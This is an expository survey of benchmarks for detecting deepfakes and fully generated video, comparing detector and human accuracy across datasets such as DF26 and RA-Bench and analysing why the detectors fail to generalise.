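Compression saves space by discarding fine detail, so the method that relies on fine texture goes from nearly perfect to worse than people. XceptionNet, an image-recognition network that the team retrained on the fakes, performs much better, particularly if a program first crops the frame to the face. Cropping became common practice and makes sense when only the face is forged, but it also discards any evidence in the rest of the frame.

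In the draft, XceptionNet was only 78.3% accurate on a separate set of 700 images, which the team had resized and compressed in ways it did not disclose to entrants.

Many developers still train on FaceForensics++. Twelve of the 17 published detectors that Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested in *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) came with settings learned from it. According to surveys cited in *Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection* (2026), the cues such detectors learn often transfer poorly to other collections.

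### The Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2019 to 2020

Facebook announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge in September 2019 with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities. It opened in December and closed on 31 March 2020. Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors who agreed to have their faces altered, rather than taking videos from the internet. The training set had 119,154 ten-second clips, 100,000 of them fake. Most of the fakes came from autoencoders, which were trained separately for 6,683 pairs of people.

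According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models. During the contest they could measure their progress on a public test of 4,000 clips, whose actors did not appear in the training set. The organisers then ran the final entries on a hidden test of 10,000 clips. Half of these were new clips made from Facebook's own footage, and half were real and fake videos from the internet.

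In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the best model on the public test was 82.56% accurate. The winner on the hidden test, a model by Selim Seferbekov that had ranked fourth on the public test, was 65.18% accurate.

The organisers chose the winner by log loss, the average of −ln(q) over all clips, where q is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time scores ln 2, about 0.69, but confident wrong answers are penalised far more heavily, and 40% of the final submissions scored worse than 0.69. Dolhansky and colleagues report that the winner scored 0.198 on the half of the hidden test made up of Facebook's own clips and 0.661 on the half from the internet, which is hardly better than answering 0.5 every time.

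These figures also put an upper bound on the winner's accuracy on the internet clips. With the threshold at 0.5, each misclassified clip has a log loss of at least 0.693. The winner's average log loss of 0.198 on Facebook's own clips therefore means it misclassified at most 0.198 / 0.693 = 29% of them, so its accuracy there was at least 71%. Since its accuracy across the two halves averaged 65%, it was at most 59% on the internet clips.

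The models still ranked the internet clips better than that suggests, with an AUC of up to 73.4%, but few of those rankings would have been usable. When the winner's threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the internet fakes, only 54% of the clips it flagged were fake. If half of the internet clips were fake, it wrongly flagged about 77% of the genuine ones.

Facebook's explanation was that detectors generalise poorly to fakes unlike those they trained on. The organisers had also deliberately made the hidden test harder by adding make-up tutorials and paintings, and by distorting most clips with overlays, frame-rate changes or face filters, some of them new to the entrants. But the winner did well on Facebook's own clips, which also had distortions and unfamiliar actors. So the main difficulty was probably the unfamiliar origin of the internet clips, which supports Facebook's explanation.

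The organisers were more hopeful that a good public score predicted performance on other videos. Dolhansky and colleagues found that models which did well on the public test tended to do well on the hidden one, and Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook's researchers took this as a sign that the same techniques would work on real deepfakes. Yet Meta also said that the top of the ranking changed significantly, with the second-placed model rising from 37th. These findings are compatible because a correlation across thousands of submissions, many of them no better than guessing, still allows large changes in rank among the best few. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), which covers a later contest, reports no major shifts between the public and private rankings.

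### Deepfake-Eval-2024: clips that people had reported

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* test entirely from material that had circulated online. They collected it from TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit site where journalists and fact-checkers, and later anyone, could submit suspicious items, and from posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The video part has 1,072 real and 964 fake clips, totaling 45 hours. Because someone had doubted each clip, the real ones are also harder than average to classify.

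| Video detector | AUC on its original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after further training on part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 96% | 63% | 82% |
| FTCN | 87% | 50% | 71% |
| Styleflow | 95% | 51% | 56% |
| Best commercial detector | not given | 79% | not applicable |

The abstract gives the average fall in AUC for video as 50%, but the table shows a fall from 93% to 55%, which is 38 points or about 41%. Either way, the detectors lost nearly all of their advantage over guessing.

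For the last column, the team trained the open detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. GenConViT then reached 75% accuracy, close to the 78% of the best of the six commercial video detectors. Chandra and colleagues infer that the companies' advantage may come mainly from better training data. Not every company had an advantage, as the second-best commercial video detector was 66% accurate and the third 59%.

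Most of these detectors assume that a fake video is fake throughout and only in the face, which causes some of their errors. The open detectors were 31% less accurate on clips that mixed real and fake faces than on other clips. Further training narrowed that gap to 17%, but on clips with altered objects, places or bodies, the gap grew from 17% to 35% after the training.

None of the commercial detectors reached 90% accuracy, the level that Chandra and colleagues expect of human forensic analysts. The 90% is an estimate from a recheck of 243 videos, not from a test of analysts. The leader of the labelling team did the recheck and disagreed with 6.6% of the original labels. This shows that trained people agree with one another, as FakeSV's annotators did, but not how often they are right. The analysts could also search for the original footage and read fact-checks, which the detectors couldn't,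 and they set aside the items they could not settle.

The labels may favour them in another way. Under the team's written rules, lips that are "crisp, clear, nuanced" and match the sound perfectly count as evidence that a video is real. If nobody had found the original, a good enough fake could have been labelled real, and a detector that caught it would have been marked wrong.

Clips from social media also carry clutter that laboratory clips lack, such as subtitles, logos and scrolling comments. Yang and colleagues collected more than 5,000 clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. One detector, LAA-Net, was 99% accurate on its usual benchmark but only 69% accurate on these clips. They then added clutter to laboratory videos. XceptionNet, trained on FaceForensics++, was right on 80.3% of the clean videos, 62.4% of those with subtitles, 58.6% with a translucent logo or text,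 and 48.7% with viewers' comments scrolling across the picture. Including clutter in the training data raised accuracy on real social media clips by only about five points.

### DF26: public speakers who never spoke

Collections of fakes from the internet rarely show which program made each one, so it is hard to learn why a detector failed. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), released in September 2026, is a more controlled test. It has 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking to a camera at an official event or in a studio, and 2,420 fake ones. All the fakes are fully generated video, so DF26 tests how well face-swap detectors work on the kind of fake that has since become easy to make.

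The team first chose the real clips, rejecting any with text on the screen or more than one face. Gemini 2.5, a multimodal model, described each clip from four of its frames, and the team gave every generator the same description. Kling 3.0, Google's Veo 3.1, Alibaba's Wan 2.6 and Grok Imagine 1.0 are commercial models. They worked from text only, and the team did not use them for official statements because of the platform's restrictions. Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and LTX 2.3 are open models, and the team ran each one twice, once from the text alone and once from the text plus the first frame of the real clip. Every clip, real or generated, is silent, five seconds long and the same size.

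The team tested nine detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++ and none built to detect fully generated video. For comparison, it also ran them on Celeb-DF++, an older test of face-swaps and animated faces.

| Detector | Celeb-DF++ | DF26, all clips pooled | DF26, average over generators | Lowest and highest generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG (temporal) | 94.3% | 49.8% | 48.2% | 20.5% and 76.5% |
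| PwTF-DVD (temporal) | 92.3% | 63.1% | 61.6% | 26.7% and 92.9% |
| GenD-PE | 89.9% | 69.7% | 72.7% | 58.6% and 88.3% |
| GenD-CLIP | 85.2% | 54.2% | 55.6% | 35.5% and 73.9% |
| GenD-DINO | 82.6% | 54.7% | 57.0% | 34.7% and 76.6% |
| DFD-HR | 81.6% | 63.5% | 63.8% | 43.9% and 84.5% |
| FSFM | 79.6% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 36.3% and 75.4% |
| Effort | 78.7% | 44.0% | 40.9% | 13.6% and 68.8% |
| ForAda | 75.6% | 56.6% | 56.4% | 38.9% and 78.0% |

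All the figures are AUCs. The pooled figure compares every fake with every real clip, so the open models count for more because they supplied two thirds of the fakes. The average gives equal weight to ten AUCs, one for each generator and mode. GenD-PE scores highest on both, at 69.7% pooled and 72.7% on average.

Neither figure shows how well a detector would do on a particular clip. PwTF-DVD has an AUC of 92.9% on Wan 2.2's text-to-video clips and 26.7% on Veo 3.1. An investigator who doesn't know which generator made a clip can't tell which AUC applies.

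An AUC far below 50% is informative. Effort's AUC on Grok Imagine is 13.6%, so it usually rates Grok's clips as more genuine than real ones. Someone who knew this could reverse the scores and get an AUC of 86.4%. By the inequality that Sadasivan and colleagues proved for text, no detector can reach that AUC unless the total variation distance between the two kinds of clip is at least 0.48. Grok's clips therefore differ substantially from real ones, but Effort, trained on FaceForensics++, treats the differences as signs of authenticity.

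Some of that difference may come from earlier compression rather than from generation. The real clips come from existing public collections and had probably been compressed before the team re-encoded them, while the generated clips were newly made. Giving all clips the same length, size and format removes the crudest shortcuts a detector could use, but may not remove traces of the earlier compression.

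### What people catch and detectors miss

The team also tested people, mostly students at technical universities. An estimated 118 participants completed 232 sessions. In each session, a participant sorted 30 silent five-second clips into real and fake, and could watch each clip up to ten times. Ten of the 30 clips came from DF26, and the others from Celeb-DF++ and another collection, DeepSpeak v2.

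People identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips in DF26. In the older collections, they did about as well on the real clips but caught more of the fakes, 74.5% and 69.8%.

Participants called 52.6% of the generated clips fake, which the paper describes as barely above chance. That is a little unfair to them. They called 24.0% of the real clips fake, and guessing at that rate would have caught about 24% of the generated ones. Their balanced accuracy was 64%, where chance is 50%.

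Participants did no better than guessing on one generator, LTX 2.3. They flagged 25.2% of the clips it made from a real first frame as fake, almost exactly the rate at which they flagged real video.

| Generator | Fakes that people caught | PwTF-DVD | GenD-PE | DFD-HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX 2.3, from a first frame | 25.2% | 79.5% | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| Wan 2.2, from a first frame | 33.6% | 87.7% | 66.1% | 73.1% |
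| Veo 3.1, from text | 47.5% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 49.9% |
| Kling 3.0, from text | 58.5% | 60.4% | 71.0% | 72.1% |
| Wan 2.6, from text | 75.2% | 71.6% | 88.3% | 64.4% |
| Grok Imagine 1.0, from text | 76.5% | 34.5% | 66.5% | 43.9% |

The detector columns are AUCs, so their values can't be compared directly with the share of fakes that people caught, but the order of the rows can. LTX's clips are the hardest for people to catch and among the easiest for these three detectors. Grok's are the easiest for people, but two of the detectors tend to rate them as less likely to be fake than real clips. People and detectors must be relying on different traces. A clip generated from a real frame starts with a believable person and room, which probably removes most of what a viewer would find odd, while the traces that the detectors respond to remain.

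Grok Imagine also had the highest quality rating of the seven generators on the leaderboard the team consulted, but people still caught three quarters of its clips. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found something similar for still images in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. They tested 524 people on faces from five image generators, and faces from newer models were not necessarily harder to recognise.

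A newsroom could use both staff judgment and detection software, since the software may catch a clip that fools the staff. But someone would have to decide which to trust when they disagree, and the best two of the nine detectors disagree with each other on Veo 3.1.

### Outdated training data or missing traces

The low scores on DF26 have two obvious explanations. The detectors may have learned from fakes that are too old, or modern generators may leave so little trace that no training would help, as pessimists about text detection predicted.

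Shykula and colleagues tested this by retraining GenD-PE, the best of the nine. They took its general-purpose image network, without the FaceForensics++ training, and trained it on official statements that one open generator had made from first frames. The training sets were tiny because there are only 71 real clips of official statements. They tested the retrained detector on the direct-to-camera and studio clips from all seven generators. With the official statements left out, the original GenD-PE has an average AUC of 76.0%, which is the baseline for this test rather than the 72.7% or 69.7% above.

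| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 66.5% | 76.6% | 88.3% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 69.9% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 50.6% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 65.5% | 72.3% |

After training on 71 examples from HunyuanVideo, the detector reached an AUC of at least 93% on three commercial generators whose output it had never processed. Clips from those three must therefore contain detectable traces, since the detector could not have scored so high if they were statistically close to camera footage.

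The other rows show that recent training data isn't enough either. Training on Wan 2.2 left the average almost unchanged because large gains and losses cancelled out. The AUC rose by 22 points on Grok and fell by 20 on Kling. Training on LTX, the newest of the three open generators, lowered the average.

A better explanation is that modern generators do leave traces, but the traces differ, and a detector learns whichever ones separate real from fake in its training examples. It transfers well to an unfamiliar generator that shares those traces, as Grok, Veo and Wan 2.6 seem to share HunyuanVideo's. Text detectors behaved the same way when Nakajima and Mizuno tried them on new language models. With so few training clips, though, luck may have partly determined which generator came out best.

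Other tests also support the idea that the training data matters most. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, two of the open detectors were on average 21% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models than on other clips. Most current video generators are diffusion models. After further training on the collection, the gap fell to 5%. Wu and colleagues tested their 17 older detectors on faces that eight newer models had animated from a photograph and a voice recording. Fifteen of the detectors, including one called TALL, had an AUC below 72%. When trained on such clips, TALL reached 99.9%.

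That last figure probably overstates how well TALL detects fakes. The real videos in FairTalking-Bench come from three video collections and the fakes from still photographs in another, so a detector can tell them apart by recognising the source. When Wu and colleagues made fakes of the same people who appear in the real videos, they found evidence that detectors had been using identity as a shortcut.

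The best performer without further training in their comparison was SBI, a small network with an AUC of 81.0%. Its developers made training fakes by blending real faces with altered copies of themselves, so it had to learn the traces of blending in general instead of the traces left by one program. This suggests a way to make detectors depend less on particular fakes. It works as long as there is some blending to find, and a fully generated clip may have none.

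None of these tests use fakes altered to beat the detector. Guo and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that such alterations lower detectors' scores further.

It remains unclear why detectors do poorly on Kling's clips. GenD-PE's AUC on them stayed near 70% whether it had trained on FaceForensics++ or on HunyuanVideo, and no detector in the DF26 tests did better than 72.1%. Kling may leave few traces, or its traces may be missing from the available training data. Training on Kling's own clips would be the obvious test, but the team bought its commercial clips through Higgsfield, a platform whose terms forbid using them to train a detector. Kling's owner doesn't face that restriction, so it could provide the strongest evidence about whether its videos are detectable. The argument for releasing Grover had already led to the same conclusion about generators and their makers.

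## RA-Bench, 2026: detectors of fully generated video tested on crisis footage

Detectors built specifically for fully generated video often have published scores above 90%. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 19 detectors and general-purpose models on footage of events such as wars, floods and plane crashes, where errors could do great harm. Most did little better than guessing. In the same year, several other groups reported accuracies of 87% to 97% on video from unseen generators.

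### Three families of detector

Classifiers are the oldest family of detectors. CNNSpot, NPR, UnivFD and ForgeLens score eight frames of a video separately and average the scores. DeCoF, D3 and ReStraV compare frames with one another.

1. It takes the middle two seconds of the clip, picks 24 frames and shrinks each to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. DINOv2, an image network from Meta, turns each frame into a list of several hundred numbers. The list works like the coordinates of a point, and similar frames give nearby points.
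3. Joined in order, the 24 points form a path. The program computes the length of each step and the angle by which the path turns between one step and the next. If dₜ is the step from point t to point t + 1, the angle is arccos(dₜ · dₜ₊₁ / (|dₜ| |dₜ₊₁|)).
4. A small neural network, trained on labelled clips, turns these measurements into a score.

If the points had only two coordinates and the first three were (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the steps would be 3 and 4 long and the path would turn by 90°. If the fourth point were (3, 9), the path would continue straight and the angle would be 0°. ReStraV works only if the paths of real and generated clips bend differently. A repeated frame gives a step of length zero, so the low frame rates in GenVidBench could help ReStraV.

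General multimodal models need no training on fakes. Liang and colleagues took 16 frames from each clip, shrank them to 256 pixels on the shorter side and gave them to the model in order, with an instruction to judge only what the frames show. They tried three versions of the instruction. The first asked only for a verdict of real or fake. The second asked for a rating from 0 to 100 and a verdict. The third and longest asked for separate ratings of texture, object structure, lighting, consistency over time, and motion, followed by a verdict. They computed balanced accuracy from the verdicts and AUC from the ratings.

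The remaining family is multimodal models trained further to recognise generated video. Skyra-SFT learned from 2,017 real and 2,017 generated clips, all labelled, and Skyra-RL then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Skyra receives 16 frames, each labelled with its time in the clip, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. BusterX++, from another group, samples two frames per second and answers a multiple-choice question.

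### Fakes that start from a real frame

Liang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a genuine still of an event and invents what happened next. They began with 675 public videos, 240 of them from DVIDS, the US military's media service. They cut these into scenes, reviewed them by hand and kept 1,830 clips of 3 to 15 seconds. The ten categories go beyond crises such as natural disasters, armed conflict and accidents to include press briefings, sports and concerts.

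Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's multimodal model, described each clip, and a second request turned the description into a prompt without names or places. Nine generators then received the same prompt and the first frame of the real clip. In one pair, the real clip shows a rocket leaving its launch pad. The generated clip starts from the same frame, with the same pad and light, but the motion that follows is synthetic.

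Four of the generators are open models that the team ran itself: Wan2.2, a faster variant called Wan2.2-Lightning, LTX-2.3 and OmniWeaving. The other five are commercial: HappyHorse, Runway, Kling, Seedance 2.0 and Hailuo. The commercial services' safety filters blocked some requests (Seedance returned 1,524 clips for 1,830 requests), which left 16,056 fakes.

This design removes several shortcuts that a detector could use, because real and generated clips show the same subjects, have no sound and went through the same final H.264 compression. Other shortcuts remain. Each generator kept its own resolution and frame rate, and the team made each fake roughly half as long as its real counterpart. A detector that measured only length would probably do well on RA-Bench.

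### Classifiers close to guessing

| Classifier | Published AUC | Average AUC on RA-Bench | Lowest and highest generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeLens | 92.9% | 61.1% | 48.1% and 69.6% |
| DeCoF | 81.5% | 60.9% | 55.2% and 72.1% |
| ReStraV | 98.6% | 56.3% | 42.5% and 68.3% |
| NPR | 67.6% | 52.2% | 44.3% and 58.6% |
| CNNSpot | 81.4% | 44.4% | 31.9% and 64.0% |
| D3 | 77.7% | 43.5% | 24.4% and 58.0% |
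| UnivFD | 89.9% | 40.7% | 32.7% and 51.2% |

The seven classifiers' average AUC ranged from 43.9% on Runway to 57.3% on LTX. With thresholds that wrongly flag 5% of the real clips, the classifiers caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging 5% of all clips at random would catch 5% of the fakes.

The threshold doesn't explain the poor results, since the AUCs are low too. Liang and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers were missing brief flaws because they sample so few frames. They gave five classifiers the same number of frames as before but took half from the moment of greatest change in the clip. The average AUC rose by one point.

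The published figures come from easier or older tests, so the drop has several causes. ReStraV's 98.6% comes from a collection called VidProM. The other six figures come from *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 detectors on AIGVDBench, a new collection of more than 440,000 videos from 31 generators. Ma and colleagues also converted every clip to H.264, and made or collected fakes for a varied set of real videos. They trained on clips from one generator, Open-Sora. Their ten general video classifiers had AUCs of 89% to 100% on Open-Sora and 66% to 84% on average over 20 open generators. Most of the loss of performance on unseen generators was therefore visible before RA-Bench. Ma and colleagues had left out Sora 2 and Veo 3, partly because of regional access restrictions.

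### What the general models answered

Liang and colleagues queried the commercial models in June and July 2026, so their results don't cover anything released later. These are the results for the bare verdict:

| Model | Fakes called fake | Real clips called real | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4% | 72.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 18.3% | 91.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5, largest version | 16.5% | 89.5% | 53.0% |
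| GPT-5.5 | 4.4% | 99.2% | 51.8% |

Gemini did best, but its balanced accuracy ranged from 54.3% on Seedance 2.0 to 74.5% on LTX. If 1% of the checked videos were generated, about 2% of its flags would be correct. GPT-5.5 classified almost every video as real. At the same 1% rate, about 5% of its few flags would be correct, which is still too low to be useful.

When GPT-5.5 had to give a rating before its verdict, the ratings separated real from fake clips somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 62.1%, close to Gemini's 63.6%. But the ratings were low for real and fake clips alike, and the verdict was nearly always "real". Someone with labelled examples could choose a better threshold for turning the ratings into verdicts.

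Some smaller models' verdicts depended more on the wording of the instruction than on the content of the clip. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 labelled 85% of fakes as fake when asked only for a verdict, but 5.5% when it had to give five ratings first. Its balanced accuracy was near 50% in both cases, because it misjudged most real clips under the first instruction and most fakes under the second. Gemini gave all five aspects the same number in 55% of its complete answers, so a moderator would be mistaken to read "lighting: 70, motion: 70" as two findings.

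### Clips that end at 5.00 seconds

Skyra had the highest balanced accuracy of anything tested, 68.5% for the SFT version and 69.5% for the RL version. A side experiment made Liang and colleagues suspicious of these scores. They had made a second set of Wan2.2 clips from the same prompts and first frames, but with every clip 81 frames long. Skyra-SFT caught 33.8% of the clips of varying length and 96.4% of the clips of fixed length, while Skyra-RL caught 38.2% and 97.7%.

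At 16 frames per second, the last frame of an 81-frame clip falls at 5.00 seconds, so the last label Skyra receives is "5.00". In the main collection, eight of the nine generators had produced some clips with that last label, and Skyra's fake recall was also higher on those clips, by 49 points for SFT and 43 for RL.

Clips of that length might contain more visible flaws, or Skyra might be responding to the label itself. To separate these explanations, the researchers kept the same 16 frames in the same order and replaced each time label with a frame number from 1 to 16.

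| | Fakes called fake | Real clips called real | Balanced accuracy | Extra recall on clips ending at 5.00 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyra-SFT, times | 49.6% | 87.4% | 68.5% | 48.6 points |
| Skyra-SFT, frame numbers | 53.6% | 55.4% | 54.4% | 1.5 points |
| Skyra-RL, times | 55.1% | 84.0% | 69.5% | 43.4 points |
| Skyra-RL, frame numbers | 60.6% | 49.5% | 54.9% | 1.4 points |

The extra recall almost vanished even though the pictures had not changed, so the label had caused it. The shortcut probably comes from Skyra's training data, where the last label is exactly 5.00 for 53.2% of generated clips and 4.0% of real ones. In ViF-Bench, a test set released with Skyra, the shares are 99.9% and 58.8%, so the shortcut would have raised Skyra's score there too.

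Some of the fall from about 69% to about 55% may be due to the unfamiliar format, because Skyra learned from frames with times attached. Most of the fall came from real clips, which the 5.00 label doesn't explain by itself. Real clips in RA-Bench last up to 15 seconds and most generated ones at most 8, so Skyra may also have used the times as another shortcut, recognising real clips by their length. This is an inference, but it fits the numbers.

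With frame numbers, Skyra's detection rate still varied widely between generators. Skyra-SFT caught 66.6% of Runway's clips but 6.7% of LTX's. BusterX++ labeled about 94% of all clips real, whichever generator had made them, and its balanced accuracy was 50%.

### Fakes that five people called real

Twenty students judged the clips without knowing their sources. Three students judged each clip, answering "real", "uncertain" or "generated". They correctly identified generated clips in 60.3% of judgments and real clips in 71.9%, but called real clips "generated" in 22.8%. At these rates, if one video in a hundred were generated, fewer than 3% of "generated" verdicts would be right, so people who judge by eye will dismiss a lot of genuine footage.

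Commercial generators fooled people more often than open models did. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open models and 52.9% of those from commercial ones, with Seedance 2.0 lowest at 40.7%. All twenty reviewers showed this difference, although some were much more suspicious than others. One identified 18.8% of the fakes as generated, and another 87.5%.

All three reviewers called 1,080 of the fakes real. Luck explains many of these, because reviewers called a fake real 33.9% of the time. If every fake had been equally convincing, all three would have called about 4% of them real, or 625 clips. Liang and colleagues therefore had two more people judge the 1,080 and kept the 633 that both called real. Kling and Seedance together generated half of these.

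Gemini caught 34.3% of the fakes among the 633 clips, compared with 49.9% on ordinary clips from the same mixture of generators. Its errors overlap with people's, unlike those of the face-swap detectors on DF26, perhaps because a general model responds to the same visible oddities. The classifiers' average AUC fell only from 49.5% to 47.5%, but it was already close to chance (50%).

### What reposting does

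A clip that reaches a fact-checker has usually passed through several platforms and editing programs. Liang and colleagues simulated this on 150 of the real clips and their 1,350 fakes. They compressed every clip twice, first with the VP9 codec and then with H.264. On top of the compression, they halved the picture's width and height, reduced the frame rate to 8 frames per second, and pasted an invented news badge into the upper right corner, first one change at a time and then all together.

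| Processing | Average fake recall, fine-tuned models | Average AUC, classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Compressed twice | 29.9% | 48.5% |
| Compressed twice, 8 frames per second | 19.8% | 49.7% |
| Compressed twice, news badge | 14.0% | 49.1% |
| Compressed twice, half size | 7.9% | 46.4% |
| All of these | 1.4% | 47.3% |

The middle column averages five set-ups: two versions of Skyra, each run with times and with frame numbers, and BusterX++. After the full treatment, they called nearly every clip real. A platform that used them would therefore get almost no warnings and could easily conclude that there were no fakes.

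The news badge is the most informative step because it covers only a small corner of the frame and leaves nearly all the evidence of generation in place. Yet it halved fake recall compared with compression alone and raised the share of real clips called real from 79.1% to 88.5%. The models treat the badge as a sign of authenticity, as some detectors of misleading short videos treated logos. Halving the picture size, by contrast, destroys fine detail that no detector could recover.

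The classifiers' scores moved in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. ForgeLens, the best of the seven on the untreated clips, fell from 61.6% to 35.6%, while DeCoF rose from 59.9% to 62.3%. The experiment used one fixed recipe, but recipes differ on real platforms. It did not include Gemini or GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show how reposting affects them.

### Groups that report success

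In *EA-Swin*, Mai, Dinh and colleagues (2026) report 97.4% accuracy on video from generators that their detector had not seen in training. The detector uses V-JEPA 2, a network already trained to represent video, and leaves its weights unchanged. V-JEPA 2 turns 32 frames into 16 successive grids of features. A small trainable network then compares each grid square with the same square at neighbouring moments, then with neighbouring squares at the same moment, and produces a score.

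The team trained the detector on 127,054 videos, about half of them real and the rest made by ten generators, including Veo 3 and Sora 2. The test used other generators, such as Runway's Gen-4, Seedance and Hailuo. It also used versions of Kling and Pika, which were less new to the detector because the training set contained other versions of both. In one test group, the exact generator of each clip is unknown, but the pool of possible models includes Veo 3, which was also used in training.

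*Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* trains a detector called FORGE against an attacker. A second classifier learns to name the generator behind each clip. For every small patch of the video, the program computes how much the patch matters for naming the generator, s_gen, and how much it matters for the verdict real or fake, s_det. It ranks the patches by

s_gen − α × s_det,

where α sets how strongly to protect evidence that the verdict needs. It takes the top tenth and alters the numbers that represent them, in the direction that most disturbs the naming of the generator. The detector then has to give the correct verdict on both the altered and the unaltered version, which discourages it from relying on marks specific to one generator. The subtraction is essential. With α at zero, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

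FORGE's accuracy was 93.9% over 29 held-out test sets and 91.9% over the 18 from unrelated families of generators. The same network without the attacker reached 89.1% on the 29, so most of FORGE's accuracy comes from ordinary training on ten generators. Its accuracy on Sora 2 was only 75.2%. When an attacker who could run the detector altered clips to defeat it, its F1 fell from 0.93 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

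*SpecSem-Net* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) combines ordinary image features with fine texture. Zhang and Wan report 87.25% accuracy on five unseen commercial generators, including Sora and Veo, after training on three open ones (their separate figures for the five average 88.4%). They generated their training fakes from descriptions of the real training clips, so subject matter did little to distinguish fake from real. They also retrained DeMamba, an older detector, which was below 70% accurate on each of the five. DeMamba averaged 92.2% in Mai and colleagues' test and 89.5% in FORGE's, so a detector's score evidently depends a great deal on who assembled the videos.

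### Why the tests disagree

Four of the classifiers in RA-Bench also appear in Mai and colleagues' test on unseen generators, where the team retrained those that could be retrained.

| Classifier | AUC on Mai and colleagues' unseen generators | AUC on RA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| ForgeLens | 97.1% | 61.1% |
| NPR | 88.6% | 52.2% |
| ReStraV | 77.5% | 56.3% |
| D3, which needs no training | 40.8% | 43.5% |

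Liang and colleagues ran each classifier with the settings its developers had released. The three trained on video from recent generators did far better, and D3, which needs no training, did about equally badly in both tests. Training therefore explains much of the disagreement, as it did when Shykula and colleagues retrained a face-swap detector for DF26. The table can't show whether the retrained classifiers learned traces of generation or peculiarities of the collection.

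The real videos in Mai and colleagues' test come from the same sources as those in their training set, and all the real videos behind FORGE's results come from a single dataset. Neither test measures false alarms on unfamiliar genuine footage. On such footage, Cakiroglu and colleagues found that detectors flag three times as many clips as they should. In RA-Bench, detectors have to recognize military footage, phone video from an aircraft window and news archives as real.

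The matched first frame is the most obvious difference, but its effect depends on the family of detector. Liang and colleagues had Wan2.2 generate the same 1,830 clips from the text alone, from the text and the first frame, and from the text with the first and last frames. The fine-tuned models' average fake recall fell from 70.5% on text alone to 42.7% with a first frame and 28.3% with both. The classifiers' average AUC was 33.4% on text alone, 50.9% with a first frame and 44.6% with both. They tended to rate the text-only fakes as more genuine than the real clips, so the matched frames can't explain their failure.

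Compression matters less in the successful tests than in the reposting simulation. EA-Swin's accuracy fell to 93.1% when Mai and colleagues compressed their clips heavily, though the precision and recall given for the same test imply about 96%. FORGE kept an AUC of 88% to 90% on five test sets after H.264 compression at three strengths. Neither group also halved the picture size and cut the frame rate, or added a badge.

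Liang and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably detect realistic generated video. This holds for the detectors they ran, as released, but doesn't extend to EA-Swin, FORGE or SpecSem-Net, which they did not test. The claim that detectors can generalise to new generators still holds, provided that they train on many recent generators and that the genuine footage resembles what they trained on. It is not yet known whether they also generalise when the genuine footage comes from a new source, or when a fake begins with a real frame. RA-Bench's pairs would be a good way to test this.

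Even at its best, EA-Swin would not be reliable enough for a platform to use without other checks. Its precision and recall on the unseen generators imply a false positive rate of about 1.5%. If 1% of uploads were generated, about 60% of the videos it flagged would be real.

### A trace left by the decoder

A different approach is to look for a trait shared by all clips from one type of generator. Most current video generators first produce a compressed version of the clip, in which one block of numbers typically stands for four successive frames. A decoder then unpacks each block into frames, whose quality varies slightly with their position in the group of four. Viewers can't see this variation, but *VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures it in four steps.

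1. They take the matching compressor and decoder, together called a VAE, from Wan2.1, an open generator.
2. They run 13 frames of the suspect clip through it, beginning at the first frame, and record how much the rebuilt frames differ from the originals.
3. They repeat this from the second frame, the third and so on, 24 times in all, and subtract each frame's average error so that difficult pictures don't distort the comparison.
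4. They compute how much of the remaining variation repeats at a regular interval.

The error is smaller when the test's groups of frames line up with the groups the generator used to make the clip, so it dips at every fourth starting point. A camera records each frame separately, so its clips don't show this pattern.

This method is the closest video equivalent of Grover's idea, because it uses part of one generator to measure clips. Like counting improbable words, it works best when that part matches the generator that made the clip. The AUC is 99.5% on clips from Wan2.1 itself, 90.4% on Sora and 52.0% on one version of LTX, whose decoder works in groups of eight frames. DF26 left open whether clips from Kling 3.0 contain traces. The AUC on them is 87.2%, so they do, though that figure depends on knowing that Kling's rhythm repeats every eight frames. With one setting for all generators,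 the score on DF26 is 76.2%, 5.8 points above the best of 15 detectors that the team had retrained on Open-Sora's clips.

Sun and colleagues also used the VAE to make training data. They passed real clips through it, processed the originals and reconstructions identically, and trained a detector to tell each original from its reconstruction. The two differ only in the decoding, so they match more closely than clips that share only a first frame. A version trained without any generated clips reached an AUC of about 91% on videos from AIGVDBench's generators.

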